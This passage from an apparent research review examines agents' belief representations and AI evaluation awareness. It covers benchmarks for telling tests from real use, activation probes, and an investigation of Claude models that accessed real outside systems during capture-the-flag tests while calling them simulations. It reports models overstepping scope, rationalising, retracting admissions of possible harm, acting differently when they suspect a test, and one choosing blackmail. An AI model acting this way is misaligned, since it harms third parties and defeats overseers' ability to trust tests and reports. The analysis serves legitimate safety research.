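Sonnet is the strongest of the three models, so its improvement in BabyAI is the study's most interesting result. It is also the hardest to explain. Every observation in BabyAI gives the positions of objects relative to the agent. Suppose the agent sees a key two steps forward and one step to the right. If it turns right and takes one step forward, the key is now two steps to its left and may be out of view. The agent can work this out from its record, but after thirty turns and steps the calculation is long and any mistake carries forward.

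The module did this calculation for the agent. It recorded each observation on a fixed grid, tracked the agent's movements, and translated its answers back into directions such as "2 steps forward and 1 step right". Those answers are deictic, like Pengi's inputs. The benchmark SAW-Bench tests a similar ability with questions about a model's surroundings relative to the viewer. An agent could fail this kind of question and still name everything in the room.

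The module also gave Sonnet facts that weren't in its observations. It contained the room's size, six cells by six, and the rule that the game never put objects within two steps of the starting point. Once the agent had seen two adjoining walls, the module could therefore list the cells where an unseen key might be. It could also print a map.

Any of these could have produced the improvement, and Kumar and colleagues didn't run the memory control with Sonnet or in BabyAI. Giving the agent a map of only the cells it had already seen would help to identify the cause. If Sonnet improved as much with that map, its difficulty was mainly with geometry rather than uncertainty about the rest of the room.

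### Calculated probabilities in the tiger problem

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested their separate belief module on the tiger problem, in which an agent can listen for a tiger before choosing between two doors. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and compared three agents. One saw only the latest sound, one kept written notes about its beliefs, and one received exact probabilities from the module.

| Agent | Opened the right door | Average number of times it listened |
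|---|---|---|
| Latest sound only | 32 of 40 | 0 |
| Written notes | 32 of 40 | 0 |
| Calculated probabilities | 38 of 40 | 1.45 |

Each game began with a sound that was on the correct side 85% of the time. The first two agents always opened a door at once, which loses points on average:

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5.$$

The game in this experiment ended when the agent opened a door, so the best policy was to wait until one side led by three sounds, which takes about 4.2 sounds on average. In the version of Kaelbling and colleagues, a lead of two is enough because opening a door starts a new round, and waiting longer delays it. The agent with calculated probabilities heard only 2.45 sounds on average, including the first, so it often stopped too early. But nobody had told it when to stop, and it still did better than the agents that opened a door at once.

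The agent's choices depended on the module. When the researchers stopped the module from using what the agent heard, the probabilities stayed at 1/2, and in 23 of 25 games the agent listened until time ran out. Changing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board gives the same kind of evidence, but here the belief is a line of text that anyone can edit.

The agent with written notes made choices that followed the sound and were right 80% of the time, but its recorded beliefs gave each door a 1/2 probability of hiding the tiger. Either the agent never wrote down what the sound implied, or the program that searched its notes for probabilities found none and recorded equal odds by default. A tester who scored only the recorded beliefs would have concluded that the agent had no idea where the tiger was.

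The module's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. In another 25 games, the same agent succeeded 84% of the time. All three agents shared instructions that covered the states, actions and rewards, but the published description of those instructions doesn't include how reliable the sounds were. If the instructions left that out, the module again supplied a fact that the other agents lacked. Chattopadhayay and Halder also planned to test an agent that could read its full record, but didn't because of the cost. The results therefore don't show that an explicit belief is better than a full record.

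In the second task, the agent had to break into a simulated network of six machines without knowing which were vulnerable, so there were 64 possible states. The agent with written notes had the highest average score, but the differences were too small to be clear with 40 games.

### Beliefs that the model writes itself

When a language model writes a description of the state from its own observations, the description can't add new facts about the environment. If the model then does better, either it had been making poor use of information it already had, or something else about the method helped.

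*Agent-BRACE* tests this idea with two small Qwen models, with three and four billion parameters. One copy of the model writes a list of statements about the environment and gives each one of seven labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second copy reads the goal, this list and the latest observation, and chooses the action. Both copies were trained on one type of text adventure and tested on that type and two others. Their average success rates were as follows.

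| Version | 3 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| No training for the copy that writes beliefs | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| A summary in place of labelled beliefs | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| One model trained to act on the full record | 58.3% | 74.0% |

The summary version did far worse than the full method, but the copy that wrote the summaries was also untrained, so a fairer comparison is with the untrained copy that wrote labelled beliefs. The labels and the list format together then account for 11 or 12 percentage points of the gap, and training accounts for more than 20. The larger model also gained little over the version that acted on its full record, and it did worse in one of the three games (69% against 75.5%).

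The evidence that the written beliefs were accurate is weak. The researchers converted the labels into probabilities and compared them with another language model's judgment of which statements were true. The average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 steps. They describe this as better than chance, but giving every statement a probability of 1/2 would score 0.25. The score may be poor partly because they counted "unknown" as a probability of zero. If half of the statements with that label are true, those statements score 0.5 on average, compared with 0.25 if "unknown" were counted as 1/2. The beliefs could therefore be more accurate than the score suggests.

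*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to larger and more recent models without training them. The model keeps a structured list of objects, their conditions and their relationships, along with what it still has to find out and do. After each update, a second call to the same model checks the list for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for claims that the evidence doesn't support. Another part of the method detects when the agent has stopped making progress and prompts it, for example, to stop repeating a cycle of actions or to look for new evidence.

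The table gives some of their success rates. LOCA-Bench consists of long tasks with a lot of text to read, and in RCA-100 the agent has to find out why a software system failed.

| Model and task | Full record | Beliefs without checking | Beliefs without recovery | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, ALFWorld | 62.7% | 73.9% | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| GLM-5.3, ALFWorld | 93.3% | 94.8% | 92.5% | 97.0% |
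| GLM-5.3, LOCA-Bench | 62.9% | 62.7% | 65.7% | 70.9% |
| GLM-5.3, RCA-100 | 32.0% | 47.6% | 42.7% | 49.5% |

GLM-5.3 had little room for improvement in ALFWorld, but in RCA-100 it solved 51 of 103 cases with the full method and only 33 with the full record. On LOCA-Bench, having the model write down its beliefs without checking them worked no better than giving it only its record. This makes sense because the model can copy its mistakes into the list of beliefs and then rely on them.

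The method takes much more computation. In the one comparison of token use, with Qwen3.7-Plus on RCA-100, it used about five times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. Luo and colleagues didn't test a version that spent those extra tokens rereading or reasoning about the full record, so the improvement might be partly due to extra reasoning. They also measured only task success and didn't compare the agents' beliefs with the true state. The agents may have succeeded because their beliefs were more accurate, or because the list of unfinished work kept them from drifting from the task.

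### Missing information or unused information

When an explicit state improves an agent's performance, the agent may have lacked that information before. Or it may have had the information in its record but been unable to work out the state, or use it, while also deciding what to do.

Hand-written beliefs don't separate these explanations well. The modules in Kumar and colleagues' experiments had the rules of the game built in, so their answers combined facts the agent had never received with conclusions it could have drawn. The failures on StateMemBench and LongMemEval are better evidence that models fail to use the information they have, because every necessary fact was in the context. Luo and colleagues' improvements also support this, though the extra computation may account for some of the gains. In Zou and colleagues' experiment with one small model, informative questions helped more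 when a better method updated the beliefs, even though the questions and replies were the same. The weakness was therefore in how that model interpreted evidence.

Correct information doesn't always help an agent. Kumar and colleagues cite *Current agents fail to leverage world model as tool for foresight* (Qian and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents a perfectly accurate simulator of their environment. The agents often didn't consult it when it would have been useful, or they misused the results. Forcing them to use it sometimes made them perform worse. A simulator may be harder to use than a belief, because the agent first has to think of an action worth trying. But the finding also means that if an agent doesn't improve when given a world model, it didn't necessarily have one already.

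A fuller experiment would compare four versions of the same agent at the same points in a task:

- The first version reads the full record and acts.
- The second reads the full record and some irrelevant text, as long as a description of the state would be.
- The third reads the full record, writes down the state, and then acts.
- The fourth reads the full record and a correct description of the state, limited to what the record implies.

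Suppose that these versions succeed 50%, 50%, 65% and 80% of the time. The irrelevant text made no difference. Making the model write down the state added 15 percentage points, so the model could sometimes work out the state but hadn't done so, or hadn't used it, when acting. Giving it a correct description added another 15, which suggests that its own descriptions contained errors. The remaining failures must have other causes, such as poor planning, bad luck or facts that nobody could have known. The third version should also have a control in which the model uses the same number of tokens to think about something else, for the reason that applies to Luo and colleagues' method.

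Asking an agent to describe the state can also change what it does next, because the answer stays in its context. To avoid this, a tester can question a copy of the agent and let the original continue. If the copy describes the state correctly but the original acts in a way that conflicts with that description, the information was available to the model but didn't guide the action.

### Results from small models

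Much of this evidence comes from models far weaker than those in wide use in 2026. Agent-BRACE's four-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 30.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 27.9% for a similar model trained to act directly. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 93.3% with only its record. The two experiments used different set-ups, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a 2.8-point improvement at a success rate near 30% is little evidence about an agent that rarely fails.

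Several of the most informative comparisons are limited by their use of small models. Kumar and colleagues compared memory with belief only in models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Zou and colleagues found poor belief updating in a model with 7 billion parameters. The stronger updaters they substituted included larger language models, so at least part of that weakness goes away with better models.

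A strong model that doesn't need help with an easy game may still need it with a harder one. Sonnet 4.6 gained little in ALFWorld but a good deal in BabyAI, and GLM-5.3 gained 4 points in ALFWorld and 17 in RCA-100. The length of the record matters too. When Luo and colleagues increased the text in LOCA-Bench from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, performance generally declined. At the longest setting, agents that maintained explicit beliefs succeeded 11 to 16 percentage points more often than those using the best alternative.

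## Tests of whether a model knows its own circumstances

An agent's situational knowledge, which many researchers call "situational awareness", is what it knows about its current state. That state includes facts about the agent itself, such as what kind of system it is, which organisation runs it and whether anyone will rely on its work. It also includes whether the agent's surroundings are real or a test. Situational knowledge is awkward to test, because asking an agent whether it is in a test gives it a reason to say yes.

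### The Situational Awareness Dataset

In 2024, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), the first large question-based test of what models know about their own circumstances. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), it has seven task categories and over 13,000 questions. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) lists some of the tasks: reporting facts about itself, recognising text it wrote, identifying the setting it is deployed in, and following instructions that depend on knowing what it is.

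*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of telling a model to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. The model has to use the fact that it is an AI, which is harder than stating it. But the correct reply is always German, so a model could pass without being able to tell one situation from another.

Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of the time, scored about two-thirds of the maximum, according to *AI Awareness* (2025). Its developer, Anthropic, has since released many stronger models, so the score is weak evidence about models in use in 2026.

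It is also unclear what the score measures. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Models may also have learned standard ways of describing themselves. A learned description is most likely to be wrong when circumstances change, for example when a developer gives the model new tools, so questions about facts that can change are more informative.

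### What an agent can infer inside a sandbox

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, often runs agents in sandboxes, which are environments with restricted access to other systems. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports an experiment in which researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, in a sandbox and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it.

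The agent identified AISI by name and worked out the full name of the employee operating it. It also identified the cloud provider and the hardware, mapped part of AISI's internal systems, and reconstructed an accurate timeline of some of AISI's research. It concluded from how it was deployed and what it knew about AISI's work that it was in an evaluation. The researchers tried to hide more after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information.

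This shows what an agent can learn when told to look, but an agent repairing software in the same sandbox might never try to find out who was running it. Hiding everything might not keep an agent from suspecting a test, since AISI notes that an empty environment can itself suggest one. Outside tests, developers have good reason to hide very little. *Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay* points out that the files and history that make a coding agent useful also reveal where it is.

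### Telling tests from real use

Most later work has tested whether models can tell if a conversation comes from a test or from real use. Pimpale, Giles and colleagues (2025), in *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, collected 198 examples from benchmarks, chat histories and agents' records. Three of the researchers rated how real each example looked, from 0 to 1, and the team treated the average as the correct answer. The team then asked language models about the examples in 162 different ways.

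The models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.8 on average. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation was about 0.8 on agents' records and 0.6 on chats. But the human ratings are a weak standard, because the raters' correlations with each other ranged from only 0.38 to 0.67. The raters also judged appearances, so a real conversation that looked artificial counted as a test. The study therefore shows that models and people have similar ideas of what a test looks like. Typical clues were multiple-choice options and artificial file names.

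Some of the same researchers took part in a follow-up study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources (Needham and colleagues, 2025). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises the design and results. Nine frontier models classified each transcript as a test or real use. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts. Needham and colleagues called this ability substantial but not yet superhuman.

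Li and colleagues built an updated version with 746 transcripts and tested 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors.

Some of this apparent skill may come from an irrelevant clue, the writing style of the AI in the conversation. When six models judged real conversations, all six rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most real. The identity of the AI explained 11% of the variation in the ratings. If the real conversations in a study come mostly from one company's models and the tests from another's, a judge can score well by recognising their styles.

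A model may also recognise public benchmarks because it saw them in its training data, but memorisation can't be the whole explanation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own tests and of real ChatGPT conversations. In every group of tests, including those from private datasets, it classified at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

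### How the question changes the answer

Users rarely ask a model whether they are testing it, so the question is itself evidence of a test. Let $t$ be the conversation so far and $q$ the question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this is a test are

$$\frac{P(\text{test}\mid t,q)}{P(\text{real}\mid t,q)} = \frac{P(\text{test})}{P(\text{real})}\times\frac{P(t\mid \text{test})}{P(t\mid \text{real})}\times\frac{P(q\mid t,\text{test})}{P(q\mid t,\text{real})}.$$

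Suppose that 1% of a model's conversations are tests, so the odds that a given conversation is a test are 1 to 99. The present conversation has features that are ten times as common in tests as in real use, which raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Then someone asks, "Is this a test?" If people ask this 50 times as often in tests as in real use, the odds rise to 500 to 99, or about 83%. The model should now say that it is probably in a test, although real use was more likely before the question.

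Li and colleagues chose AUROC because it depends only on how the model ranks conversations by their likelihood of being tests. Asking the question doesn't change that ranking if it multiplies the model's odds that a conversation is a test by the same amount every time. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, because the question might raise suspicion more in ambiguous conversations than in clear ones. They also have to assume that models answer honestly, which neither their study nor earlier ones tested.

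An open question, such as what the model can infer about its situation, is less leading. Pimpale and colleagues thought that such questions might better resemble ordinary use, but found that the answers usually distinguished tests from real use less well. A model might describe its programming project and never mention a test that it would have identified if asked.

The wording of a pointed question also affects the answer. Li and colleagues questioned GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of professional tasks. The model gave the answer that indicated a test at most 5% of the time when they asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% of the time when they asked about the interaction's origin. These answers need not conflict, because a benchmark can include tasks taken from practical work. But a tester who asked only about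 motivation would have concluded that the model almost never recognised these tests.

The wording of the question can also cause false alarms. In a comment on the report by Pimpale and colleagues, Fabien Roger described showing Claude Sonnet 4 about 100 prompts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding agent and asking whether each was meant to help a real user or to test the AI. The model classified 94 of them as real on all three attempts, and the other six looked as though they might have been tests. When the question instead came from an auditor who said that some conversations may be synthetic, the model flagged far more prompts as possible tests, including obviously ordinary ones.

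Roger showed the model each prompt as a document instead of continuing the conversation. He worried that a model that had just done something harmful might excuse it by claiming it had thought the situation was fake. This method avoids that problem, but it measures how a separate copy judges a finished transcript with hindsight rather than how the acting model judged its own situation as it went along. The copy's answer shows that the transcript contained the clues, but the acting model may not have noticed them.

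### What models mention without being asked

Testers can avoid influencing the answer by waiting for a model to bring up its circumstances itself. In early 2024, testers asked Claude 3 Opus about a sentence on pizza toppings in a long collection of unrelated essays. Nadeau recounts in *AI pulls back the curtain* that the model answered correctly and then remarked that somebody might have inserted the sentence as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention.

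Models' unprompted remarks about being tested are a poor guide to how often they recognise tests. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, yet unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to show that a fall in remarks could mean either that a model recognises fewer tests or that it has stopped mentioning them. Anthropic acknowledged the same problem in its published account of testing Opus 4.6, which is quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*.

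The gap was larger in OpenAI's study. In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. A separate copy identified nearly all of them as tests. Williams and colleagues also counted reasoning about how the model was being overseen, which they call "metagaming", and found it in 62% to 76% of those tests. The result therefore depends on which remarks are counted, even for the same runs.

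What a test finds also depends on what the tester can read. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but they couldn't read its reasoning. They could read the Claude models' reasoning, but their count of mentions could overestimate how often those models believed they were being tested. They counted any mention of a possible test, even a hypothetical one, and the models often went on to reason confidently as if the situation were real.

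One way to interpret the count is to compare it with the rate in real use. Williams and colleagues found explicit statements about being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that, in all but one set of tests, the model mentioned testing about as often as in real use. The report warns that this doesn't show the model was unaware of the tests.

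### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway. Nadeau describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 noticed that a situation was artificial and chose blackmail regardless. In another, QwQ-32B suspected that a user was testing its limits and refused a racist request. We can't tell from the models' remarks alone whether either would have acted differently if it had not suspected a test.

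To find out whether suspecting a test changes how a model acts, researchers add or remove the suspicion and compare the model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues summarise mixed results. In one study, editing a model's reasoning about evaluation changed how often it took covert actions. In another, adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A correct answer to "Is this a test?" is therefore weak evidence about how the model will act.

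### Readings of activations

A probe could in principle detect that a model recognizes it is being tested, even if the model is never asked and never says so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) made probes for six open-weight models from pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7.

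But the probes' readings barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 for all six models and was mostly no better than for a random direction in the activations. Pushing the activations toward "test" did make models mention tests more often, so the direction has some effect on what they write. The probes may also have responded partly to subject and style, because the tests and the real conversations came from different collections of text.

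To check a probe properly, a researcher needs to know which prompts the model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to record this by training the model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its reply whenever it recognised a test, while keeping any mention of tests out of its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading activations, including ten linear probes, but none reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

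The sign is an imperfect record of recognition, however. The table gives the share of replies that contained it.

| Source of the prompts | No statement about testing | Told that this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment scenarios | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| WildChat real conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% |

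In the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, the sign almost never appeared, even when the model was told outright that this was an evaluation. Either the model disbelieved the instructions or, more likely, it believed them but failed to produce the sign. So when a probe and the sign disagree, the sign may be the one that is wrong. The result is still discouraging for the use of these methods on a new model, where there is no sign to check against.

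Each way of measuring recognition can miss it or report it when it isn't there, so each needs its own check.

| Measurement | What it can miss | What it can wrongly count | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Facts the model knows but leaves out | Vague remarks that a grader takes as recognition | Follow with a pointed question to a fresh copy |
| Pointed question | Recognition that the wording fails to bring out, or that the model hides | Suspicion created by the question | Ask about real conversations too, in several wordings |
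| Unprompted statements | Recognition the model doesn't write down | Passing doubts it doesn't believe | Count the same statements in real use |
| Activations | Recognition in a form the probe wasn't trained on | Differences in subject or style | Use tests and real tasks with the same content |

According to Business Standard, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more often than current methods can detect. The company therefore plans to use evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as results from monitoring models after release.

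### Mistaking a test for real use, and real use for a test

Testers usually want an agent to mistake the test for real use, because its behaviour then better predicts what it will do after release. To find out when this happens, Souly and colleagues took real tasks that AISI staff had given to a coding agent and reran them in a simulated environment. When they showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test, most models did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

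The models did much better when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. They often pointed out that these tasks were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real ones. Souly and colleagues conclude that their simulation removed most of the clues in the environment but not those in the task itself. A model that called every high-stakes task a test would do well on this comparison but would misclassify a real high-stakes task.

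OpenAI's researchers also removed clues from the task by taking real conversations up to a user's message and having a new model write the next reply. The rates on all three measures of recognition were then within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Even a low rate of mistaking real use for a test can matter, because most conversations are real. Suppose a model labels 99% of tests as tests, but also labels 5.38% of real conversations as tests. If half of its conversations are tests, its "test" labels are correct about 95% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is a test, they are correct less than 2% of the time. A study with equal numbers of tests and real conversations would therefore make these labels look much more reliable than they are in ordinary use.

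Some of these errors depend on how the tester defines a test. Williams and colleagues found that in many of the real conversations GPT-5.2 classified as tests, users were informally trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. The researchers counted all of these as real use because they came from ChatGPT's ordinary traffic. But a user who gives the model a puzzle to see whether it can solve it is testing the model, so GPT-5.2 was arguably right to classify such conversations as tests.

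An agent that is fairly sure it is in a test can still do harm by acting on that belief. Suppose it is 95% sure that a database is a dummy. Deleting it would save ten minutes, but if the database is real, somebody would lose 100 hours of work. The expected loss is five hours, so the agent should leave the database alone.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes recognising a simulation from recognising an alignment test, because the two can bias results in opposite directions. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in reality, so a test would overestimate how often it misbehaves. The test would underestimate this if the agent behaved better than usual because it realised its alignment was being tested.

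A test can also have real consequences, as it did in 2026 when agents under evaluation reached other organisations' systems. Asking an agent whether it is being tested therefore doesn't establish whether it knows that its actions matter. A better question, from EvalDetectBench, is whether a subtly incorrect answer would be likely to affect anyone in the real world. An agent being tested on a live system should answer yes.

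## An investigation of agents that took the real internet for a simulation

During tests in 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations while describing them as parts of a simulation or an exercise. Anthropic's prompts had wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. The company then had to work out what the models had believed about their situation. Its researchers had the full record of what each model read, wrote and did. They could also run more copies of the same models and read their activations, and they knew for certain that the systems were real.

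### A false statement in the prompt

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which developers use to measure a model's ability to break into computers. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag", on another machine. An error in the set-up had left internet access open. The prompts also didn't state which systems belonged to the exercise, so a model that found a new system had to decide whether that system was a permitted target.

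Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, explained the incidents by what the models believed. Having read that they had no internet access, they took the systems they found to be part of the simulation, "arguably reasonably". Anthropic therefore considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the program that surrounds the model.)

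Some facts in the July account already did not fit this explanation well. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was real and carried on. Another, Claude Mythos 5, wrote early in its run that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The date was poor evidence, because a model in real use normally sees dates later than its training data.

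By the end of August, Anthropic suspected "motivated reasoning", meaning that the models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them keep thinking they were in a simulation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also advised testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An agent that finds a working connection has reason to doubt either the claim that it has no access or that the connection is real, but an instruction not to access the internet still applies.

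Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers seven runs by four models, each lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic withdrew the July explanation and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It instead blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

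### The same evidence without the history

Most of the investigation concerned Mythos 5, which reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. To find out whether the model could recognise what it was looking at, the researchers showed each of its tool outputs to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copy saw nothing else from the record and had to say whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system.

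The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address whether it was real in the other 27%.

Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but that its context biased it towards calling the same evidence simulated. The difference between the copies and the acting model is large, but their situations differed in more than one way. The copies hadn't read the statement that there was no internet access, and such a statement is usually a good reason to interpret evidence differently. They also had to answer a direct question, while the acting model was busy with a task and could ignore that question.

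The September assessment doesn't report a control in which fresh copies judged outputs from a simulated system, so the 79% is hard to interpret. If the copies would also call 75% of simulated outputs real, a verdict of "real" would multiply the odds that a system is real by only 79/75, or about 1.05. If they would call 10% of simulated outputs real, the verdict would multiply the odds by 7.9. Builders of these exercises include realistic details on purpose, so it is possible that the copies would often mistake simulated outputs for real ones.

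A better experiment would show copies of the model a mix of real and simulated outputs. One group would see only the output, a second would also see the original prompt, and a third would see both plus the acting model's early conclusion that it was in a simulation. If the second group could still tell real outputs from simulated ones and the third could not, the error would have come from the model's own reasoning. If the prompt alone led copies to call real outputs simulated, the false statement in the prompt would explain much of the error.

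### Stopping the run to ask

The researchers also cut off the record at many points, added a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled several answers. The original run had already finished, so the questions couldn't influence what the model had done.

The rate at which Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might have real effects peaked at about 88% shortly after action 70, when it committed to a plan that would affect outsiders. The rate stayed around 60% until about action 170, dropped to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model carried out the plan around action 1,400. Meanwhile, the model kept meeting systems that existed only on the real internet, so what it saw gave it little reason to become so much surer that it was in a simulation.

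The rate of admissions changed sharply after the program around the model condensed the model's record to save space. After the first summary, at about action 870, the rate fell from between 5% and 25% to almost nothing. After the second, at about action 1,690, it jumped to about 40% and then settled near 30%. Nothing in the outside world explains a jump of that size at that moment, so the model's answer evidently depended on which parts of its history were still in its context. The second summary may have left out some of the model's earlier arguments for a simulation, though the answers alone can't confirm this.

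The wording also mattered, with admissions rising from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. The effect is modest and could have another cause, since calling a question private also hints that there is something to confess.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and claimed that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to at most 1 or 2%.

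The model had received no new evidence between those two answers. The follow-up question had only pointed out that its estimate conflicted with its behaviour, and the model resolved the conflict by changing the estimate. Anthropic notes that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believes. Both answers may fail to be honest reports if the model works out a new one each time from the text in its context.

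### Changing the evidence

Because questions show only what a model says, the researchers also tested whether its view of the situation affected what it did. They edited the evidence in the record and let the model continue for five turns. The edits added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, or signs that they were fake. The table gives approximate results from the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan.

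| Evidence in the record | Reasoning says the target may be real | Model acts outside its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11% | 45% |
| More signs of a real system | 88% | 45% |
| More signs of a simulation | Almost never | 45% |

Adding signs that the system was real greatly changed what the model wrote but hardly changed what it did. At a slightly earlier point, when the model was only looking at what it could reach, it acted outside the sandbox in 74% to 89% of replays, and the added signs again had no clear effect. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at either the real system or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

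An agent can also say that a target may be real without acknowledging that its actions may affect real people or systems. When the researchers asked about such effects after the edited turns, 10% of the answers acknowledged them with the original evidence, 17% with signs of a real system and 3% with signs of a simulation. These figures combine both points in the run. The margins of error are wide, and the difference between 10% and 17% could be due to chance.

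One edit did stop the original plan in every replay. The researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was neither an emulation nor a replica. In 22% of replays, the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So what it read about its surroundings could affect its actions, but only when the text ruled out a simulation.

Part of the explanation may be that the model tended to continue what it was already doing. The researchers inserted a reminder, at different points before a harmful action, that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

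| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

After three turns, the instruction was still in the context and nothing had contradicted it. If a tester had asked the model then what was in scope, it might well have answered correctly. StateMemBench found that models failed to use facts stated in long conversations, but here the model failed to use the instruction after only three turns.

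### Hints from activations

The researchers looked for signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. One tool compares the activations at each position with those that normally come before a given word. When the model called its environment simulated, activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Another tool, a natural language autoencoder, translates activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model explicitly mentioned a simulation, this description suggested that something was real, although the model's text contained no such doubt.

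These results are consistent with an unstated doubt, but they are weak evidence for it. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and Anthropic warns that the second tool can invent things. "Real" is also ambiguous, because it might mean only that a page loads and works, whether the page belongs to a company or to a convincing exercise. Running the same tool on a model that is correctly describing a simulation would show how often the tool produces the word "real" anyway.

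The tool also described 103 of the model's answers to the researchers' questions as rationalisations, out of 2,430 in which the model had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. But the model was arguing for continuing in those answers, so a phrase such as "building a justification" might just describe the text. Anthropic considers these readings inconclusive on their own and found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

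### A model that tested its surroundings

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet, but an unreleased research model of about the same ability did. That model reached the internet while searching for its assigned target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then used about 50,000 tokens on experiments and deliberation before concluding that it was inside a complete replica of the internet.

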